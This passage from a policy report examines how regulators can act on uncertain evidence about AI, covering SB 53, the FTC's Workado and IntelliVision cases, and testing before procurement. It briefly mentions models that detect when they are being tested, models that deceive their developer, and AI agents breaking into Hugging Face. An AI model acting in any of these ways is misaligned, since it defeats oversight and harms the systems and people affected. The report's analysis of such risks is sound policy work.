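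These cases show that companies can hide what they know for decades. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, some of which have published damaging findings about their own models. The California report says it does not mean to suggest the motives are the same. People still cite both cases because the dangers turned out to be real. Measuring how often early warnings are right would require also counting the ones that turned out to be wrong.

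Bommasani and colleagues add a third case, the internet. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, but by then the weaknesses were built into the network's design and hard to remove. Early choices last in laws as well as in networks, so the case is an argument for caution as well as for speed.

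### The best case for waiting

A person can take the dangers of AI seriously and still oppose early rules. Companies pay to comply whether or not the danger is real, and a small company has fewer sales to spread the cost over. Complying costs more if every state writes its own rules. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the United States, including over 130 in New York. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state bills would impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the local benefits. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI companies and would share those costs. But the problem they identify is real, because state legislators have little reason to count costs that fall elsewhere.

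Even disclosure can do damage if detailed safety reports reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use, as R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns.

The most serious objection is that a rule may stay in force after the systems that prompted it are obsolete. Suppose a bar association had banned AI legal research in 2024, after Stanford researchers found high error rates in the leading tools. A year later, the ban would have kept lawyers from using tools that, in Vals AI's test, were more accurate than lawyers working without AI. Laws that identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them can become outdated in the same way.

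Until there are new rules, courts can still use existing laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime. For example, a court convicted the student behind the 1988 program under a 1986 computer crime law. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, which is little help if the harm is irreversible.

Together these points make a strong case against bans and licences, which could mistakenly deprive everyone of something useful. They make a weaker case against a duty to report incidents, which is less burdensome and can be repealed without much harm if it proves pointless.

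### Working a decision through

A simple calculation shows how much an agency's decision depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a harmful capability. Restricting the model needlessly would do 10 units of harm, and failing to restrict it if it has the capability would do 20. A correct decision would do none.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a disputed capability is real. If the agency waits and the capability is real, the loss is 20. If it acts and the capability is not real, the loss is 10. The expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 from waiting and 0.7 × 10 = 7 from acting, so waiting is slightly better. The agency should act only if the chance that the capability is real exceeds 10 / (10 + 20), or one in three.

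Now suppose the agency can first run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the capability is real. It acts if the test finds the capability and waits if not. It can still make two mistakes:

- The capability is real and the test misses it: 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.2.
- The capability is not real and the test reports it: 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4.

The expected loss falls to 2.6. The best the agency could do without the test was 6, so the test is worth paying up to 3.4 for. Different costs change both the decision and the value of the test:

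| Cost of needless action | Cost of failing to act | Loss from waiting | Loss from acting | Loss from following the test | Most the test is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 40 | 12 | 7 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 20 | 6 | 21 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 60 | 7 | 13.4 | 0 |

In the last row the agency should act at once, because even an accurate test is no use if its result can't change the decision. After a reassuring result there would still be about a 10% chance that the capability was real, which is enough to justify acting when so much is at stake.

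A test is also worth less if it misses real capabilities, which is more likely when elicitation is weak or the model detects that it is being tested. If the test in the first row caught only half of the real cases, with the same rate of false alarms, its value would fall from 3.4 to 1.6. The calculation assumes that no harm happens while the agency waits for the result.

Many people would dispute the 30%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. This objection is strong for events without precedent, but weaker for whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, because testers can try it.

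The agency may not need an exact starting probability. With the costs in the first row, the test could change the decision for any starting probability between about 11% and 67%. An official who thinks the chance is 15% and one who thinks it is 60% disagree about whether to act now, but they can agree to run the test if it is cheap enough.

Developers and the public may find it hard to agree on how much a wrong decision would harm each of them. The developer loses sales if a restriction proves needless, while the public suffers most of the harm if nobody restricts a dangerous model. Each side will tend to estimate its own loss as the larger one, so an agency should publish the estimates it used and who supplied them.

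### Rules that change with the evidence

The burden of proof determines whether a model can be sold when tests are inconclusive. The model stays on sale if the agency must prove it is dangerous, but not if the developer must prove it is safe. The burden also affects who pays for good tests, because a company that can sell its model until somebody proves harm has little reason to look for any. But nobody can prove that a model will never help a criminal, so a rule that puts the burden on the developer must specify how much evidence is enough. It makes sense to put the burden on developers where a missed danger would do serious harm, and on the regulator where a needless ban would. Companies already bear the burden for advertising claims, under the duty of substantiation.

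An if-then rule sets the response before the evidence arrives. For example, a rule could require a developer to offer a model only to vetted customers if the model breaks into a hardened test network in more than two of ten attempts. People who disagree about whether or when models will get that far can still agree on what should happen if they do. The rule has to specify the test, the tester, the deadline and what happens if nobody can run the test.

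Temporary permission suits products whose effects only show up in use. A health ministry could let three hospitals use a record summariser for a year, on condition that doctors grade a random sample of summaries each month. Permission would end automatically unless the results were good enough for the ministry to renew it. Without an automatic end, the hospitals might come to depend on the product and the ministry might never look at the results.

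Review dates do the same for rules. A legislature can make a law expire after three years unless members vote to keep it, or require an agency to report on whether its thresholds still make sense. The first option is stronger, because a legislature can ignore a report.

Reporting duties supply the evidence that the other tools depend on. In the calculation, a duty to report incidents is a kind of test, and it is worth having if its total burden is smaller than the harm from the mistakes it prevents.

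### What California turned into law

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly independent audits and a way to shut models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Several of the state's members of Congress had also opposed the bill, citing a lack of scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

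Newsom then asked three academic leaders for advice, and their working group published the California report in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill but set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that government should use companies' expertise and check their claims independently. New evidence emerged while the group was revising its draft that spring. For instance, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

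In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which was meant to implement the recommendations. The table compares the main recommendations with the bill's text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does |
| --- | --- |
| Companies disclose their safety practices | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and may redact secrets |
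| Outsiders check companies' claims | The same developers describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require an audit |
| Whistleblowers get protection | Employees who work on critical safety risks get it |
| Someone collects reports of harm | Developers report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
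| Thresholds adapt as technology changes | A state department recommends changes every year, and the legislature decides |

The law does more for "trust" than for "verify". An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, a date the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the audit requirement among the provisions that legislators removed to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that the main duties cover. They took away the attorney general's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The California report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and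 public information as key instruments of transparency. The legislature repeated that sentence in its findings but left out third-party evaluations.

SB 53 requires each large developer to write and follow a framework that works as a kind of if-then rule. The developer decides which capabilities would count as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also lets a developer with lax thresholds comply fully.

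The definition of a critical incident is also narrow, because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in may not have qualified, though the definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Near misses are useful evidence because nobody has been hurt yet, and a law meant to produce evidence ought to cover them.

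A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as a way to ease the evidence dilemma and a "critical first step", but concludes that California must strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The praise is not independent, because the paper's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, and another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led that report and has since joined Anthropic. These ties make the criticisms more persuasive than the praise. The state's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how much evidence the law has produced.

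New York and Illinois have followed California, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois included the audits that California had dropped. In September 2026 California adopted standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks.

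### The evidence that US regulators receive

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. Critics of the AI industry have worried that companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the sources commenters cited.

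The researchers chose 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates, files without usable text and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. In a check against 101 comments that people had marked up by hand, about 80% of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations present. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

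| Commenter | Citations compared with businesses, at equal length |
| --- | --- |
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with studies. Tran and colleagues add that companies can also seek influence through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

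More than half of the 779 organisations in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses. The paper's results contradict the claim in its discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Of the research articles that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. But 64% of businesses' self-cited articles were preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

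Preprints made up 42% of all citations to research articles, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Because the field moves fast, an agency that ignored preprints would miss much of the latest work. Agencies should check whether a preprint has since changed or appeared in a journal, as 44% of the preprints in the study later did.

Counting citations is a limited way to measure evidence. A company may support its comment with unpublished data from its own product, which could be more useful to an agency than ten references but would not be counted. A cited website could be a careful technical report or an advertisement. The study also did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether regulators took any notice. The businesses that commented may not be the ones calling for evidence-based policy, so Tran and colleagues go too far when they suggest that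 businesses' thin citations conflict with the industry's calls for it.

A well-supported comment may still change little. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also cite a study in which former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments containing data. An AI agency could ask for data directly in its request for comments, telling any company that describes its product's performance to state the version, the test and the result, and to submit any confidential figures separately.

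## Acting against claims that lack support

Some unsupported claims are already illegal, so an agency doesn't always need a new rule to act against them. In the United States, the main tool is advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it in an ad, a duty known as substantiation.

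A regulator has less to prove when companies must have support for their claims before they advertise. Suppose the vendor of the record summariser advertised 95% accuracy without having tested the product. In its policy on substantiation, the FTC emphasises that a firm breaks the law if it has no reasonable basis for a claim before the ad appears. The agency would not have to grade any summaries, and the vendor could not undo the violation with a good test afterwards. The FTC can still consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, and it probably wouldn't bring one if a sound test then showed that 96% of summaries were accurate.

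The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the claim. At a minimum, it must have the evidence its ad implies. For example, the FTC says the claim "Two out of three doctors recommend ABC Pain Reliever" requires a reliable survey. Similarly, an accuracy figure with a decimal place implies that somebody measured the accuracy. If an ad implies no particular kind of proof, the FTC considers several factors, including the benefits and costs of getting the evidence.

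### Competent and reliable evidence

For many claims, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado defines this as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that the profession generally accepts as giving accurate and reliable results. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when considered with all other relevant and reliable evidence. A vendor therefore can't cite one favourable test and ignore three unfavourable ones, or rely indefinitely on a test of an old version.

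The definition does not name a type of study, but for health benefits the FTC generally expects randomised controlled trials, according to Covington's *FTC Issues New Guidance on Health-Related Claims* (2023). The FTC sets no minimum number of trials, and gives more weight to results that an independent study has replicated. A company that advertises a chatbot as improving patients' health should expect the FTC to ask for a trial.

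Courts may accept less evidence than a regulator's expert demands. Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* describes a case in which the FTC's expert rejected Bayer's evidence because it included no randomised, double-blind trial of the full product. The court sided with Bayer, finding that the expert's view conflicted with the long-standing meaning of the standard.

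Workado's claim was about accuracy, so it called for a test on the kind of text its customers would submit, not a trial.

### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. From November 2022 to June 2024, its website carried claims about the tool, including that it was 98% accurate and could detect text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The company also said it had trained the tool on text that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. For about a year, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

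According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build, train or test the model. It used a free model from Hugging Face, made by two Norwegian students for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that the model was 98.2% accurate on such abstracts, close to the 98.3% that Workado advertised. The students had also trained versions on Wikipedia text, but Workado did not use those.

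The students' figure was sound evidence for a claim about research abstracts, but Workado applied it to marketing copy and other everyday writing, where it lacked external validity. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, and Workado could have found the problem in their published results. On a mix of human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

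The FTC did not run its own test. In its April 2025 press release, it reported that independent testing had found an accuracy of "just 53 percent" on general-purpose content. The students were independent of Workado, although they were testing their own model. But 53% was the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, while accuracy also counts the human-written texts it correctly identified as human.

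The difference matters a great deal to a student accused of cheating. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which people wrote 500 and AI wrote 500:

| Performance | AI essays caught | AI essays missed | Human essays wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% on both kinds, as advertised | 490 | 10 | 10 |
| 74.5% accuracy overall, 53.2% of AI texts caught | 266 | 234 | 21 |
| 53% on both kinds, as the press release suggests | 265 | 235 | 235 |

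The essay counts are invented, and the middle row assumes that both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. On that assumption, the detector missed nearly half of the AI essays but wrongly flagged about 4% of the honest students. A reader of the press release might have expected it to flag nearly half of the honest students.

The mix of essays also affects the accuracy figure. If AI had written only 100 of the 1,000 essays, the detector in the middle row would catch 53 of them and wrongly flag about 38 of the 900 human ones. Its accuracy would rise to about 92%, although the software had not improved. About two in five of its flags would be wrong. A tool that never flagged anything would score 90%. An advertised accuracy figure therefore means little unless the vendor also states the mix of cases and the rate for each kind of error.

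Workado's 98% claim is still unsupported, since 74.5% is also far below that figure. The complaint is worded more carefully than the press release, and its comparison with a coin toss applies to marketers who use the tool only to check whether their AI-written drafts would be detected.

### What Workado must now do

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, dated 21 August 2025, allows it to claim that any of its AI-detection products is effective only if the claim isn't misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for several years. The order normally lasts 20 years. It doesn't require Workado to pay a fine or refund customers.

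The most useful part for other regulators is the list of records Workado must keep for any test it relies on. They include:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and measures
- the test data, where they came from and how many cases of each kind they contained
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the data suit the way customers are expected to use the product
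- the statistical analysis, including tables of each kind of error.

The company must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints, because a rule that covered only favourable tests would let it throw away the unfavourable ones.

The public won't necessarily see the evidence behind a company's claims. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include that duty, although one of its clauses still refers to it.

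The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, asked the FTC to go further and make Workado submit its products to independent testing. EPIC (2025) argued that consumers can't test the products and that the company had shown it couldn't be trusted to. The FTC declined, replying that evidence can include independent testing but that the order already required enough support for any claim. EPIC's proposal would have made future claims more credible, but this case didn't arise from a lack of outside testing, since outsiders had tested the model on suitable text and Workado advertised a different result. An independent test would have helped only if the order had also specified what kind of text to use.

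### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision, a Californian company, claimed that its face recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim and lacked adequate support for its statement that nobody could fool the software with a photograph or video. IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* puts the true number at about 100,000 people.

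Workado had a real result, but for the wrong kind of text, whereas IntelliVision claimed "zero bias", which hardly any test could support. Even if a test found identical error rates for men and women, the confidence interval would leave room for a small difference. It would be possible to test a claim such as "false match rates differ by no more than a factor of two between these groups". Outsiders could also easily compare IntelliVision's claims with its rivals', because NIST's public face recognition tests had covered its software. Biometric Update reports that the results undermined IntelliVision's claims.

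The FTC announced its case against IntelliVision in December 2024 and made the order final in mid-January 2025. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. IntelliVision can still advertise a lack of bias if it has "competent and reliable testing", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024).

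### Where advertising law falls short

Enforcement usually comes after customers have paid. The final order against Workado came almost three years after the first claims and a year after the company stopped selling the subscription. The order provided no remedy for students whose teachers had trusted the tool.

The duty to substantiate claims also suits advertisements better than other statements. Statements to investors fall mainly under securities law, where the regulator generally has to show that a statement was false or misleading, not just that the company lacked evidence. A briefing to a minister is not an advertisement. The duty is also designed for companies that claim too much, so it would be awkward to use against a developer that told officials its model was of little use to hackers when it had barely tested for that.

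Political priorities affect which cases the FTC brings and which orders survive. In December 2024 it banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool gave people the means to deceive consumers, and that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson later became chairman, and in July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

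The FTC then cancelled the Rytr order. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, it gave these reasons:

- The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of such use.
- The tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit.
- The complaint did not show that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury.
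- An order with no violation behind it burdened innovation and protected nobody.

The first two reasons have some merit, because makers of word processors aren't held responsible for every lie that people type. But the FTC's majority had changed since 2024 even though the facts in the complaint were the same, so companies and consumers can't assume that a 20-year order will stay in force for its full term.

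The Rytr case is weaker evidence that the FTC has lost interest in capability claims, because it concerned what customers might do with a tool, not whether the tool worked as advertised. In the same document, the FTC promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC also approved the Workado order by three votes to none, a month after the Action Plan appeared. Two of those votes came from Ferguson and Holyoak, who had opposed the Rytr order.

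### Asking for evidence before paying

A public buyer can refuse to pay until the vendor has shown that the product works, without waiting for a misleading advertisement. But it needs to read the contract first. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI platform with a clause forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed at the last minute, so the vendor may have included it only out of habit.

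US federal agencies already have several legal reasons to evaluate what they buy:

| Source | What it asks of agencies | Weakness in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government Performance and Results Act, 1993 | Set goals, measure results and report them | Agencies can choose goals they expect to meet |
| Evidence Act, 2018 | Plan studies of important programmes | Little money, and wide freedom to choose what to study |
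| Federal Acquisition Regulation | Plan tests and check that purchases meet the contract | Often treated as paperwork |
| White House budget office memos, 2025 | Test high-impact AI in realistic conditions and monitor it | A later administration can withdraw them |

The acquisition rules resemble advertising substantiation in that contractors must keep evidence that what they supply meets the contract's quality requirements, and hand it over when the agency requires it. Ho and colleagues conclude that this puts the burden of proof on the vendor. But the burden covers only requirements in the contract, so a vendor doesn't have to prove its system is accurate if the contract doesn't mention accuracy.

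Agencies often leave out important measures when they evaluate AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo had beaten all its targets. These included uptime, the number of cargo inspections and the value of drugs seized, but not how often the system was wrong. The department also listed 26 AI uses in 2024 that affected people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 did not mention AI.

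Staffing is part of the reason. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation staff. A central government unit that had completed over 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists.

A trial in Colorado shows what agencies can miss without a proper test. The state's labour department, working with researchers at Stanford, randomly assigned the use of a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Reviewers liked the tool, and results looked better than in earlier years, but it saved no time compared with the control group. A department that had relied on staff feedback would have paid for a time saving it didn't get. The tool may have made work more consistent across reviewers, which could be a good reason to buy it.

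Ho and colleagues want Congress and the budget office to make "no testing" clauses unenforceable in contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. They also point out that the 2025 memo on buying AI protects an agency's right to share a vendor's test results internally, but leaves unclear whether that includes sharing them with outside evaluators working for the agency. Buyers can clarify this in the contract.

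Testing delays a purchase, and some vendors will object to that. But it may help a good product from an unknown company, because a test gives the buyer a reason to choose something other than the best-known brand.

### A model contract condition

The GovAI FactSheets, in which more than half of the vendors gave no performance results, suggest that asking for evidence is not enough unless something depends on the answer. A hospital buying the record summariser could include a condition like this:

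> The vendor claims that at least 95% of the summaries that release 3.2 writes, with the settings delivered to the hospital, contain no error or omission that could change a patient's treatment. Before paying, the hospital randomly draws 600 records of patients discharged from its adult medical wards in the past year. Two doctors chosen by the hospital check each summary against the full record, and a third settles disagreements. The vendor may not see the records beforehand, keep them or train on them. The product passes if at least 566 summaries contain no such error or omission. If it fails, the vendor may correct it and the hospital repeats the test once, on new records. If it fails again, the hospital may cancel without paying, and the vendor pays for both tests. The hospital may repeat the test after any new release and stop paying if the product fails. It may share the method and results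 with regulators, outside evaluators and other public buyers.

The threshold is 566 out of 600, slightly below 95% (570), because a product whose true rate is exactly 95% would miss 570 by chance nearly half the time. That product has about an 80% chance of reaching 566 on the first attempt, and about a 96% chance with the retest. A product whose true rate is 92% has about a 4% chance of passing in two attempts, assuming the vendor doesn't improve it in between.

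If each doctor spends 15 minutes on a summary, the first round of the test takes 300 hours of doctors' time, so small hospitals might do better to run one test together on records from all of them. They could also use a smaller sample, but then more good products would fail or more bad ones would pass.

Clause 5 also makes the result useful to the FTC. If the summariser fails, the hospital can send the results to the FTC, which can then ask what evidence the vendor had when it first advertised 95%.
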